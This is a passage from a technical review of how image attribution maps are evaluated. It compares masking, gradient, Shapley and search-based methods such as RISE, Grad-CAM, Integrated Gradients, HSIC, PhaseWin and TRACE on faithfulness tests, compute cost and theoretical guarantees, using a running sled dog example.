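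Their solution is to take the area when the least important regions are removed first and subtract the area when the most important are removed first. A random order then scores zero on average, whatever filling replaces the removed regions. With this score, the 40 benchmarks produced seven different rankings, which differed only among neighbouring and low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance of the score across the benchmarks fell from more than 0.01 to 0.0005.

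In the sled dog example, removing regions from least to most important produces the same pictures as insertion, in reverse order. The measure gives 0.13 for the Shapley order, 0.10 for LIME's default order and −0.03 for occlusion, which is slightly worse than chance. It settles the tie between deletion and insertion by counting them equally, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't follow from the definition of faithfulness. Consistency doesn't prove that the measure is right either, because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

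Hesse and colleagues ran their single-deletion test on models with and without mask training, and the two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.89. Mask training therefore changed some places in the ranking but left the overall order similar. The results differed more from those of gradual deletion, the only one of four tests that always favoured maps with their signs removed. When they recalculated the map after every deletion, several signed maps scored better than unsigned ones. An ordinary deletion test calculates the map once, for the complete photograph, and then tests it on nearly empty pictures, where a different map might apply.

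The problem remains open. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) introduces a shared platform covering eight methods, six architectures and four datasets, because earlier studies used settings too different to compare. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) propose checking the tests themselves with methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, before relying on them. Until such checks are routine, a faithfulness score means little unless it is reported with the values used to fill removed regions, the size of those regions, the order of removal and the score for a random map.

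## How black-box and gradient maps compare when measured

Masking maps usually score better than plain gradient maps of the same network on insertion and deletion tests. Their lead shrinks or disappears against stronger gradient methods, and on some other tests gradient maps score better. Most published comparisons were made by researchers who were also proposing a method of their own.

### Comparisons from 2018 and 2021

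Petsiuk and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2018. They used validation images from ImageNet and explained each network's top class.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
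| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE had the best score in every column, ahead of Grad-CAM, the one white-box method. Its lead over LIME on VGG16 deletion was 0.003, little more than the standard deviation of 0.0025 across repeated runs of RISE. The methods also used very different amounts of computation, from thousands of forward passes for RISE to a single one for Grad-CAM.

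RISE may have benefited from filling masked areas with a colour similar to the deletion test's, but this probably doesn't fully explain its lead over Grad-CAM. On ResNet50, it led by 0.050 on insertion and by only 0.016 on deletion, and insertion starts from a blurred picture, which RISE never uses.

Grad-CAM was the only gradient method in the table. In 2021, Fel and colleagues repeated the deletion test with many more gradient methods, using 2,000 ImageNet images and four networks, and included a random deletion order for comparison.

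| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Input gradient | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| Gradient times input | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
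| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Sobol, total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |

Integrated Gradients had the lowest deletion score on three networks, and the Sobol method beat it by 0.002 on the fourth. Even gradient times input, which takes one forward and one backward pass, beat both RISE and Sobol on three of the four. On EfficientNet, RISE was only 0.005 better than a random order, and Grad-CAM was slightly worse than random.

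The occlusion scores are hard to believe. A map with no information should score about the same as a random order, but occlusion did far worse on all four networks. Petsiuk and colleagues had found it only slightly behind Grad-CAM. The ranking may have been reversed. Fel and colleagues describe occlusion as giving each region the model's score while that region is hidden. In the sled dog example, those scores are 0.7 for the head, 0.9 for the body and 0.6 for the harness, so anyone who read a high score as high importance would remove the useless body first. This explanation is a guess about their code, but the occlusion row is weak evidence against the method.

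The success of Integrated Gradients should also be treated with some caution, because this test greys out individual pixels. If a map scatters its highest scores across the picture, greying out those pixels produces something like noise. As with the ptarmigan photograph, the noise alone may lower the model's score. Tests that remove whole regions give scattered maps less of this advantage, and Integrated Gradients did much worse on them in 2026.

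### Pointing at the object

Petsiuk and colleagues also compared RISE with several white-box methods on the pointing game, taking those methods' scores from an earlier publication. The strongest of them was CAM, Grad-CAM's predecessor, which works only on networks without fully connected layers. On ResNet50, CAM beat RISE by 90.6% to 88.9% on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and by 58.4% to 55.6% on the larger MS COCO. On VGG16, where CAM had no result, RISE scored highest on both datasets.

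Fel and colleagues later ran the methods themselves, using common reimplementations.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the picture | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Input gradient | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Sobol, total index | 87.7% | 89.6% | 54.6% | 57.3% |
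| Sobol, signed | 89.8% | 86.7% | 55.2% | 57.5% |

Always pointing at the middle of a VOC image is right 69.6% of the time, and the input gradient on ResNet50 is only 2.7 percentage points better. Grad-CAM and the masking methods score close together, and which one leads depends on the network. RISE scored 86.4% on VOC with ResNet50 in this comparison but 88.9% in 2018, when its standard deviation between runs was only 0.6 points. Differences between implementations can therefore be as large as the differences between the leading methods.

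The pointing game is a poor substitute for a faithfulness test, as Grad-CAM's results show. Grad-CAM points at the object about as reliably as RISE does, but Integrated Gradients scored better than Grad-CAM on deletion on every network. Similarly, the signed Sobol map usually points better than the unsigned map but had worse deletion scores on all four networks. Fel and colleagues suggest that the sign helps in pictures with several kinds of object, where hiding a different object may cause the largest change in the score. ImageNet pictures usually feature one object, so the sign helps less there.

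### Region-level tests from 2026

Two comparisons from 2026 rank superpixels instead of pixels. Gu and colleagues used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per network, divided each image into 50 superpixels, and converted each pixel map into one score per superpixel. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, which has the same first author, used 64 superpixels. Both tested ResNet-101, trained on labelled images, and two versions of CLIP, RN101 (which uses a ResNet for images) and ViT-L/14 (which uses a large vision transformer).

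In the table, the ViT-L/14 results come from Gu and colleagues, and the other two columns come from the later comparison. Each cell gives the insertion score first and the deletion score second.

| Method | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ResNet-101 | CLIP RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.676 / 0.262 | 0.625 / 0.227 | 0.434 / 0.116 |
| RISE | 0.636 / 0.316 | 0.622 / 0.248 | 0.450 / 0.111 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.649 / 0.279 | not applicable | not applicable |
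| IGOS++ | 0.522 / 0.415 | 0.484 / 0.356 | 0.259 / 0.193 |
| Input gradient | 0.440 / 0.478 | 0.466 / 0.375 | 0.339 / 0.210 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.421 / 0.501 | not tested | 0.343 / 0.219 |

IGOS++ uses integrated gradients to optimise a mask. Gu and colleagues also tested the two ResNets, and their scores for the methods in the table are all within 0.03 of those shown. This suggests that the results are repeatable and don't depend much on the number of regions. It isn't independent confirmation, though, because some of the same researchers worked on both comparisons and used mostly the same procedure.

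On both ResNets, the two masking methods, HSIC and RISE, clearly beat all the gradient methods. Their scores are almost equal, although in Gu and colleagues' runs HSIC used 1,536 forward passes per image and RISE used 5,000.

Neither comparison includes a random order, which makes the scores hard to interpret. In the sled dog example, occlusion's mean insertion score of 0.63 is below the average of 0.68 over all six possible orders. We can estimate a random order's score from the tables. Revealing regions in a random order produces the same mix of pictures as removing them in a random order, so if both tests use the same filling, a random order should score about the same on insertion as on deletion. The insertion score minus the deletion score then shows roughly how far a map beats chance.

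On CLIP ViT-L/14, this difference is 0.41 for HSIC, 0.37 for Grad-ECLIP, 0.32 for RISE and 0.11 for IGOS++. It is −0.04 for the input gradient and −0.08 for Integrated Gradients, so neither beat chance. On the ResNets, the input gradient beat chance by 0.09 and 0.13.

Converting pixel maps into region scores may account for part of this. RISE and HSIC start from coarse grids, so averaging their maps over superpixels changes little. A gradient map can change sharply from one pixel to the next, so its region scores depend heavily on how the pixels are combined. If positive and negative pixel values cancel, for example, an important region may end up with a score near zero. The 2026 results show that these gradient maps rank regions badly, which is compatible with the 2021 finding that some of them rank pixels well.

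#### A gradient method made for the network

Results for Grad-ECLIP, the gradient method designed for CLIP's transformers, weaken the claim that masking is generally more faithful. On ViT-L/14, it beat RISE on both insertion and deletion but trailed HSIC by 0.027 on insertion and 0.017 on deletion. The gap between Grad-ECLIP and the two general-purpose gradient methods was much larger. How well a gradient method suits the architecture may therefore matter more than whether a map comes from gradients or masks.

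Neither comparison reports classification results for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or any Shapley method. The omission of Grad-CAM matters because its maps are smooth and should lose little when converted to regions. In 2018 its scores were much closer to RISE's than those of the gradient methods in the ResNet columns are.

Blücher and colleagues' experiment on ResNet-50 is more informative about Shapley values, which beat the best gradient-type method. The margin was smaller when the Shapley calculation and the test filled in removed pixels differently.

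*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* says that perturbation and Shapley-style methods achieve "only moderate faithfulness". Its results support this for RISE and HSIC if "moderate" means well below search methods, which reached insertion scores of about 0.84 on ResNet-101. The evidence for Shapley values comes from other work.

#### Explaining mistakes

People often want an attribution map because the model got something wrong. Gu and colleagues therefore collected 2,000 misclassified images for each network and made two maps of each, one for the class that the model chose and one for the true class that it missed. These are the insertion scores on CLIP ViT-L/14:

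| Method | Correct prediction | Wrong class the model chose | True class it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.404 | 0.145 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.413 | 0.199 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.649 | 0.396 | 0.183 |
| IGOS++ | 0.522 | 0.304 | 0.118 |
| Input gradient | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.100 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.421 | 0.247 | 0.093 |

Scores fall from left to right because the model gives the class in question a lower probability to begin with, so they are comparable only within a column. HSIC leads for correct predictions but falls well behind RISE and Grad-ECLIP for the missed class. On ResNet-101, HSIC was also slightly ahead of RISE for correct predictions but scored 0.110 against RISE's 0.146 for the missed class.

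A likely reason is that HSIC ignores whether a region raises or lowers the score. Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a sled dog "snowmobile" because there is a snowmobile in the background. Hiding the snowmobile may change the score for "sled dog" more than hiding any part of the dog, so HSIC would rank it highly. The insertion test then reveals the snowmobile early, and the score for "sled dog" stays low. RISE averages the scores themselves, so it ranks the snowmobile near the bottom. A method that keeps the direction of each effect is therefore better for finding out why a model missed the right answer, even if one that ignores direction does better on correct predictions.

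#### A test that gradient methods win

Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity for the two CLIP models. This test removes random sets of regions, adds up the attributions in each set and correlates the totals with the drops in the score. A value of 1 means the totals predict the drops perfectly, up to a constant scale.

| Method | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP RN101 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.189 | 0.205 |
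| Input gradient | 0.188 | 0.208 |
| IGOS++ | 0.179 | 0.222 |
| HSIC | 0.160 | 0.184 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.160 | not applicable |
| RISE | 0.151 | 0.173 |

Ranking the methods by μ-fidelity almost reverses their order on insertion. IGOS++ on CLIP RN101 and Integrated Gradients on ViT-L/14 each have the lowest insertion score and the highest μ-fidelity of any method.

μ-fidelity uses the relative sizes of the attributions and not just their order. It also tests sets that a good map would never pick first, whereas insertion and deletion follow the one order that the map gives. The result depends on how many regions are removed together, too. In the sled dog example, removing one region at a time gives occlusion's scores a correlation of 1 and the Shapley values a correlation of −0.05. Removing two at a time gives occlusion −0.62 and the Shapley values 0.82.

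All the values in the table are low, so even the gradient methods, which lead, are poor at predicting what happens when a random set of regions is removed. Still, the reversal shows that masking maps are more faithful on the insertion and deletion tests but not in general.

### A network with a known answer

All the tests so far use a trained network's responses to altered pictures as evidence of what it relies on. Checking a map directly requires knowing what the network uses, and planting a cue in the training data doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on artificial images with relevant objects in the centre and near the edge. It classified every image correctly but used only the objects near the edge. A test that assumed the network used all the relevant objects would have given a correct map a lower score for leaving out the central ones.

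This is why *AttributionLab* sets the weights of its pixel-counting network by hand. In the main version, each image contains patches of several colours on a uniform background, and the network has to find the most common colour. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which is comparable to a small ordinary classifier. Pixels of the target colour raise that colour's probability, and pixels of rival colours lower it.

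Zhang and colleagues compare each map with the true one by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the map's total weight that lies on relevant pixels. Recall is the map's average strength on those pixels, after the map is scaled so that its highest value is 1. The F1 score combines the two as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), and a method passes if it reaches 0.5. For example, a map with 60% of its weight on relevant pixels and an average strength of 0.5 there has an F1 score of 0.55, just above the threshold.

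| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | With the true background colour as the baseline | With a black baseline |
| Occlusion | With the true background colour as the filling | With an incorrect filling |
| LIME | With superpixels from SAM, a trained segmentation model | With superpixels from the older Felzenszwalb algorithm |
| DeepSHAP | When the test ignores signs | When the test checks positive or negative pixels separately |
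| Grad-CAM | For positive pixels, the only kind it can show | |
| Extremal Perturbations | For positive pixels, the only kind it can show | |

Integrated Gradients needs gradients and occlusion needs only queries, but both passed with the right baseline and failed with the wrong one, so access to the network's internals didn't determine which passed. The true background had a brightness of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel, and Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline that a person could hardly tell from it. This network is unusually sensitive to colour because it responds only to exact values, but a photograph has no true baseline for the user to look up.

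The LIME result confirms that the choice of superpixels can determine whether a map is faithful. With a third segmentation algorithm, Quickshift, LIME failed at a stricter pass mark of 0.6, while the SAM version still passed. Grad-CAM found most of the relevant pixels but lost precision because enlarging its coarse map blurs the edges. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues compared the smooth methods with a smoothed ground truth, so the smooth methods that passed did so on a slightly easier test.

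#### Do insertion and deletion find the right ranking?

Because the true maps are known, Zhang and colleagues could also evaluate the usual perturbation tests. They ranked the attribution methods by F1 score for positive pixels and again by these tests, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. They did this for two versions of the network. The first ignores any colour it wasn't designed for. In the second, unfamiliar colours trigger extra channels with random connections to the counting stage, which imitates a trained network's unpredictable response to unfamiliar pictures.

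| Test | Unfamiliar colours have no effect | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N, much like μ-fidelity, compares the sum of the attributions in a set with the effect of removing that set. It agreed best with the truth in both versions. Insertion, the main measure in the 2026 comparisons, did worst, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the truth once unfamiliar colours disturbed the network.

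This is a serious reason for caution about the tables above, but it doesn't overturn them. Zhang and colleagues chose how strongly unfamiliar colours would disturb their network, and a trained classifier may react less. Their network also counts pixels one by one, whereas a photograph's classifier responds to shapes and textures that can remain recognisable when some regions are missing. The large differences in the 2026 results, such as the gap of about 0.16 in insertion between RISE and the input gradient on ResNet-101, are probably not all due to the masks. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03, which separate HSIC from RISE or Grad-ECLIP in several cases, are much less reliable.

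None of these scores measures whether a map helps a person. In the husky experiment, more students noticed the snow after seeing LIME's maps, but they saw no gradient maps, so it can't show which kind is more useful. To find out, researchers would have to give one group masking maps of a model's predictions and another group gradient maps of the same predictions, then ask both groups to predict the model's answers on new images. If the group with the higher-scoring maps predicted no better, the faithfulness scores would be a poor guide to how useful a map is.

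### Passes and seconds

Black-box and gradient methods differ much more clearly in computing time than in faithfulness. Fel and colleagues timed several methods on ResNet50 with an Nvidia Tesla P100, a data-centre chip from 2016, and averaged the times over 100 runs.

| Method | Passes for one map | Seconds for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | 0.015 |
| Input gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.031 |
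| Sobol, total index | 3,936 forward | 6.4 |
| RISE | 8,000 forward | 13.2 |
| Extremal Perturbations | Repeated forward and backward | 26.5 |

RISE took nearly 900 times as long as Grad-CAM. At these speeds, mapping 10,000 images would take about two and a half minutes with Grad-CAM and 37 hours with RISE. The slowest method in the table uses gradients, so access to a model's internals doesn't always make a method fast.

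RISE and Sobol both took about 1.6 milliseconds per pass, so the time a masking method takes depends largely on its number of passes. Running 64 masked images at once kept the time per pass low. A commercial service that handles one query at a time, each taking a tenth of a second, would need over 13 minutes for RISE's 8,000 masks and about two and a half minutes for HSIC's 1,536. If it charged a tenth of a cent per query, one map would cost $8 with RISE and $1.54 with HSIC.

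Cutting the number of passes also reduces quality. With 492 passes instead of 3,936, the Sobol method's deletion score on ResNet50V2 worsened from 0.121 to 0.151. Grad-CAM scored better on the same network, at 0.141, with a single forward pass, though Fel and colleagues call the 492-pass result competitive.

Gu and colleagues measure map quality relative to compute by multiplying the insertion score by 10,000 and dividing by the number of forward passes. On CLIP ViT-L/14, HSIC gets 4.39 and RISE gets 1.27. They warn that this ratio can favour poor maps that took very few forward passes. For example, a random order takes none, so its ratio would be infinite.

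Grad-ECLIP is the obvious method to try first for someone who has the weights of CLIP ViT-L/14, because it gets within 0.03 of HSIC's insertion score with about one forward and one backward pass. HSIC's 1,536 passes may still be worthwhile for a few important images. Someone who can only query the model can't use Grad-ECLIP. For that user, the measurements suggest using HSIC rather than RISE to explain correct predictions when queries are limited, and RISE to find out why the model missed the true class.

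## Why one score per region falls short, and what direct search adds

On ResNet-101, the best search methods reach insertion scores of about 0.84, while RISE reaches 0.62. A common explanation is that masking and Shapley methods give each region a single number, although the model responds to combinations of regions. Spelled out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. An attribution map gives each region one number, and a reader predicts the score of a set of regions by adding up their numbers.
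2. The sum is right for every set only if each region adds the same amount whatever else is visible.
3. Image classifiers combine regions, so what one region adds depends on the others.
4. Therefore no map predicts the effect of every removal.
5. Masking and Shapley methods produce such maps, so they can be only moderately faithful.

In the sled dog example, the Shapley values of the head and harness add up to 0.63, but the two regions together score 0.9. The values of the head and body add up to 0.68, but together they score 0.6. Ranking the two pairs by these sums therefore puts the head and body first, although the head and harness score higher.

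No three region scores can add up to the right prediction for every combination of regions. Adding the predictions for head and harness together and for the body alone, then subtracting those for the harness alone and for head and body together, always gives 0, because each region's score is added once and subtracted once. The same calculation with the true scores gives 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.7. The errors in the four predictions have to make up this 0.7, so at least one of them is 0.175 or larger. Giving the head 0.45, the body 0.325 and the harness 0.275 keeps every error within 0.175, while the largest error of the Shapley values is 0.27.

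The first four steps hold for any model whose regions interact, but they don't fully support the fifth. The size of the error in the sums depends on how strongly the regions interact, which varies by model and picture. The insertion and deletion tests also use only the order of the regions, and one score per region can express any order, including the best one. Using one score per region therefore can't explain why RISE scores lower than search on these tests.

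A region's average effect over many masks is a poor guide to which region to reveal next. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* points out that a region may contribute a lot on average, and so have a high Shapley value, yet be redundant with one that is already visible. In the sled dog image, for example, the body has a higher Shapley value than the harness, but once the head is visible, only the harness adds anything.

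### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger negative result that covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They consider a user who sees an attribution but not the model, and who must choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour, for example that the score rises or that it falls when a feature increases slightly.

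The result holds when the attributions satisfy completeness (they add up to the change in score from the baseline) and linearity, and when the class of possible models includes models that behave differently near the input than elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this last condition.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the worst case, a rule's rate of correctly detecting a rise and its rate of correctly ruling one out add up to at most 1. Ignoring the attribution and guessing "rise" 70% of the time also gives a total of 1, with rates of 70% and 30%.

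Two single-feature models can have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways when the feature increases. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The first model's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.6 at the input and keeps rising. The second model's score rises from 0 to 0.9 at the halfway point, falls to 0.6 at the input and keeps falling. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.6 in both cases, but a slight increase in the feature raises the first score and lowers the second. The same problem can occur for one feature of a model that adds up separate functions of many features, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear and give zero attribution to a feature that a model ignores.

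Shapley values alone also can't show whether a whole region, such as the body, is needed. Imagine a second classifier in which the head, body and harness always add 0.417, 0.267 and 0.217 to its score. Its Shapley values equal those of the original classifier, but hiding the body lowers the second classifier's score by 0.267 and leaves the original's at 0.9.

These worst-case results prove that the class contains misleading models, but not that trained classifiers are usually misleading. They also don't cover RISE, LIME or the plain gradient, because those methods' scores needn't add up to the prediction. That exclusion isn't evidence that the methods work.

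Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that someone who can state the question precisely can often answer it by querying the model. One forward pass with the body hidden shows that the sled dog's score stays at 0.9. Testing each of 64 regions this way takes 64 passes. This approach helps less when the user has no particular question yet and wants to use a map to find one.

### Giving each region more than one number

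Another remedy is to add scores for pairs of regions. If S is the set of regions already visible, the interaction between regions i and j is

I(i, j | S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

A negative value means the two regions' contributions overlap, and a positive value means the regions contribute more together than separately. For the head and body, the interaction is −0.5 when the harness is hidden and −0.6 when it is visible. Averaging over random orders, as the Shapley value does, gives the Shapley interaction index, which is −0.55 for this pair. The index is 0.15 for the head and harness and 0.05 for the body and harness.

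These three numbers show that the head and body can substitute for each other, while the head and harness reinforce each other. The ordinary Shapley values don't show this. Pair scores can also improve predictions. A model built from the three single-region dividends and the three pair dividends predicts every score correctly except that of the complete picture, where it gives 1.0 instead of 0.9.

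Scoring pairs of regions makes the explanation longer. A picture with 64 regions has 2,016 pairs, too many to read, and may also have important interactions among three or more regions. A practical display would show only the few strongest pairs.

A region's effect may also change as more of the picture appears. *DECAF* (You, 2026) distinguishes effects that have the same size but different meanings. It gradually reveals two versions of an image, one with a factor changed, from the same uninformative starting point and compares their scores along the way. If the fully revealed versions get clearly different scores, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the fully revealed versions get nearly equal scores, all earlier differences count as fragility.

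Suppose one version of the sled dog picture starts with only the body visible and the other starts blank, and we add the head and then the harness to both. Their scores differ by 0.5 at first and by 0 after each addition. Because the finished versions score the same, the whole 0.5 counts as fragility. If the first version instead starts with only the harness, and we add the head and then the body to both, the scores differ by 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.3, and all of this difference counts as evidence.

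You's audit of 72 image classifiers compared cases in which the total response was almost the same but the models behaved differently. The largest of the three components matched the independently measured behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the total response. The second figure was bound to be low, because matching the cases on total response had removed most of the differences it could detect. The 96.4% is more impressive, but the component labels need careful interpretation. As You acknowledges, fragility doesn't identify a cause. In the sled dog example, fragility comes from redundancy, and a developer who took the word literally might wrongly conclude that the model's use of the body was unstable.

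### Greedy search

LIMA, a search method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Less is More* (2024), builds its order greedily:

1. Start with no regions selected.
2. Add each remaining region in turn to the selected ones and score the result.
3. Permanently select the region that gives the best result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every region has a place in the order.

According to Gu and colleagues, LIMA scores a set by

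F(S) = v(S) + v(all) − v(all except S)

The first term is high if the set is sufficient, meaning that the set alone produces the class score. The rest is high if the set is necessary, meaning that removing it makes the score drop sharply.

For the sled dog, the head alone scores 0.8, the body 0.5 and the harness 0.4, so greedy search selects the head first. Adding the body then gives 1.4 and adding the harness gives 1.3, so the final order is head, body, harness. If the search used only v(S), it would add the harness second, because head and harness score 0.9 while head and body score 0.6. The choice of objective therefore affects the explanation even when the search procedure stays the same.

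With 64 regions, the first step tests 64 candidates, the second 63, and so on, for a total of 2,080. Each candidate needs one pass with the set kept and one with it removed, which makes 4,160 passes. The measured average is about 4,080, probably because the segmentation algorithm sometimes returns slightly fewer regions. Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the number of passes.

Greedy search also never removes a region after selecting it. If two regions identify an object only when both are visible, neither appears useful alone, so the search may select both late.

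### PhaseWin

Gu and colleagues designed PhaseWin to avoid testing every remaining region at every step. It works in phases:

1. Test every remaining region once with the regions selected so far, and record how much each adds to F.
2. Select the region with the largest gain, called the anchor.
3. Compare the other gains with the anchor's. Put the high ones in a pool, leave the middling ones for the next phase and discard the very low ones.
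4. Place the best regions from the pool in a small window and retest only the most promising of them. Select a region or postpone it, then refill the window.
5. End the phase when a retested gain falls too far below the current reference gain, or when the pool is empty, and return to step 1.

Suppose a scan finds gains of 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.001, with cut-offs at 50% and 1% of the anchor's gain. PhaseWin selects the first region, puts the second in the pool, defers the third and discards the fourth. Greedy search would retest all three remaining regions before its next choice.

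Gu and colleagues prove that the number of passes can grow in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. Their proof assumes that regions form a limited number of blocks, such as the pieces of a dog's head, in which the first piece adds a lot and later pieces add little. If a finer segmentation cuts the same blocks into more pieces, the number of phases needn't increase. In practice, PhaseWin uses about 1,800 passes for 64 regions, less than half as many as greedy search.

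The savings reduce quality more in some cases than in others. Across 27,000 comparisons on three classifiers with coarser segmentations, greedy search scored an average of 0.041 higher on insertion. The 13.1% of comparisons with a gap above 0.10 accounted for more than half of greedy search's total lead in the cases where it was ahead.

Gu and colleagues examined the three pictures with the largest gaps and found that the superpixels had split the evidence into small, unstable fragments. Greedy search found these fragments because it kept retesting everything. Using fewer, larger regions closed most of the gap. They attribute such cases to a mismatch between the segmentation and the model's reliance on noisy or background evidence, rather than to a general weakness of PhaseWin. That explanation fits the examples, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for errors, because if a classifier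 does rely on a scrap of background, that is the region they most need to find.

### TRACE

Often a user wants a few important regions and has no use for a ranking of all 64. TRACE (Top-k Region Attribution via Cross-Entropy) searches for a set of exactly k regions. In the classification experiments in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, k is 8. There are about 4.4 billion sets of 8 regions out of 64, and TRACE tests at most 160 of them:

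1. Give every region the same starting weight, θ = 0.
2. Draw 32 sets of eight regions at random. Regions with higher weights are more likely to appear.
3. Show the model each set alone and record the class score.
4. Take the seven sets with the highest scores, and calculate the share p of them that includes each region.
5. Use these shares to update the weights, and return to step 2.
6. After five rounds, return the best set found in any round.

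The update first pulls each share slightly towards the average, so that no region becomes impossible to draw, and then moves the weight most of the way to its new value:

q = 0.95 · p + 0.05 · k/n

new θ = 0.3 · θ + 0.7 · log( q / (1 − q) )

If a region appears in six of the seven best sets in the first round, its weight θ becomes 1.06, while the weight of a region in none of them becomes −3.55. The chance of drawing a region is always proportional to exp(θ), so the first region is now about 100 times as likely as the second to be drawn next.

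TRACE weights a region according to how well the sets containing it score. A harness that helps only when a head is visible will appear in high-scoring sets alongside heads, so its weight will rise even if it scores poorly alone. But TRACE does not guarantee that the set it returns is the best one. If 0.5% of random sets came within 20% of the best possible score, 160 random draws would find at least one of them 55% of the time. If each round also multiplied the odds of drawing such a set by 1.5, the chance would rise to 88%. TRACE assumes these rates for illustration and does not measure them.

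To get a complete ranking, TRACE orders the eight regions greedily and keeps just enough of them to reach 80% of the set's score. Greedy search or PhaseWin then ranks all the remaining regions. This start can save passes because it replaces the early steps of greedy search, which have the most candidates to test. CoPAIR, from the same paper, instead starts by merging the 64 regions into about 16 larger areas and looking for the best area or pair of areas.

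### Scores on insertion and deletion

These results are for correctly classified ImageNet pictures cut into 64 regions. Each cell gives the insertion score first and the deletion score second.

| Method | ResNet-101 | Passes | CLIP RN101 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.841 / 0.130 | 4,080 | 0.668 / 0.046 | 4,080 |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 / 0.148 | 1,750 | 0.569 / 0.050 | 1,790 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.821 / 0.158 | 1,520 | 0.638 / 0.075 | 1,760 |
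| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 / 0.142 | 3,730 | 0.685 / 0.072 | 3,580 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy search | 0.839 / 0.145 | 3,650 | 0.704 / 0.075 | 3,390 |

Greedy search beats RISE by about 0.22 on insertion for both networks, and by 0.12 and 0.06 on deletion. These gaps are much larger than most differences among the masking methods. On CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search scores 0.843 on insertion, and starting with TRACE raises this to 0.868.

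A smaller experiment on 100 pictures suggests that TRACE's choice of regions matters. Greedy search alone had an insertion score of 0.839. Starting it from a random set of regions lowered the score to about 0.826, while starting it from TRACE's set raised it to 0.872. A single round of TRACE gave 0.846, so most of the improvement came from the updates to the weights.

### The guarantee behind greedy search

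Researchers have often justified greedy attribution by treating the objective as submodular. A submodular function has diminishing returns, so a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. If a function is submodular and never falls when a region is added, greedy search always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value for the same number of regions.

Gu and colleagues prove that the usual objective F can't be submodular except in a trivial case. The proof starts from a symmetry. For any set A, v(A) and the score of the remaining regions cancel when the values of F for the two sets are added, so

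F(A) + F(all except A) = 2 · v(all)

Submodularity also has an equivalent form. For any two sets A and B, it requires

F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A or B) + F(A and B)

where "A or B" contains every region in either set and "A and B" contains only those in both. If this holds for all sets, it also holds for the sets of regions outside A and outside B. Using the symmetry to replace each of those values with 2 · v(all) minus the value of the opposite set reverses the inequality:

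F(A) + F(B) ≤ F(A or B) + F(A and B)

Both can hold only if the two sides are always equal. Each region then adds a fixed amount to F whatever else is selected, so sorting the regions once by that amount would give the best order without any search.

The sled dog example breaks the rule. Adding the body raises F by 0.5 when nothing is selected, but by 0.6 after the head. The body is redundant with the head for producing the score, but removing both leaves a score of only 0.1, and a lower remaining score raises F.

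Earlier guarantees that relied on F being submodular therefore don't apply to models whose regions interact. Greedy search still gets high measured scores. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because insertion scores are higher when gains come early, and greedy search takes the largest gain available at each step.

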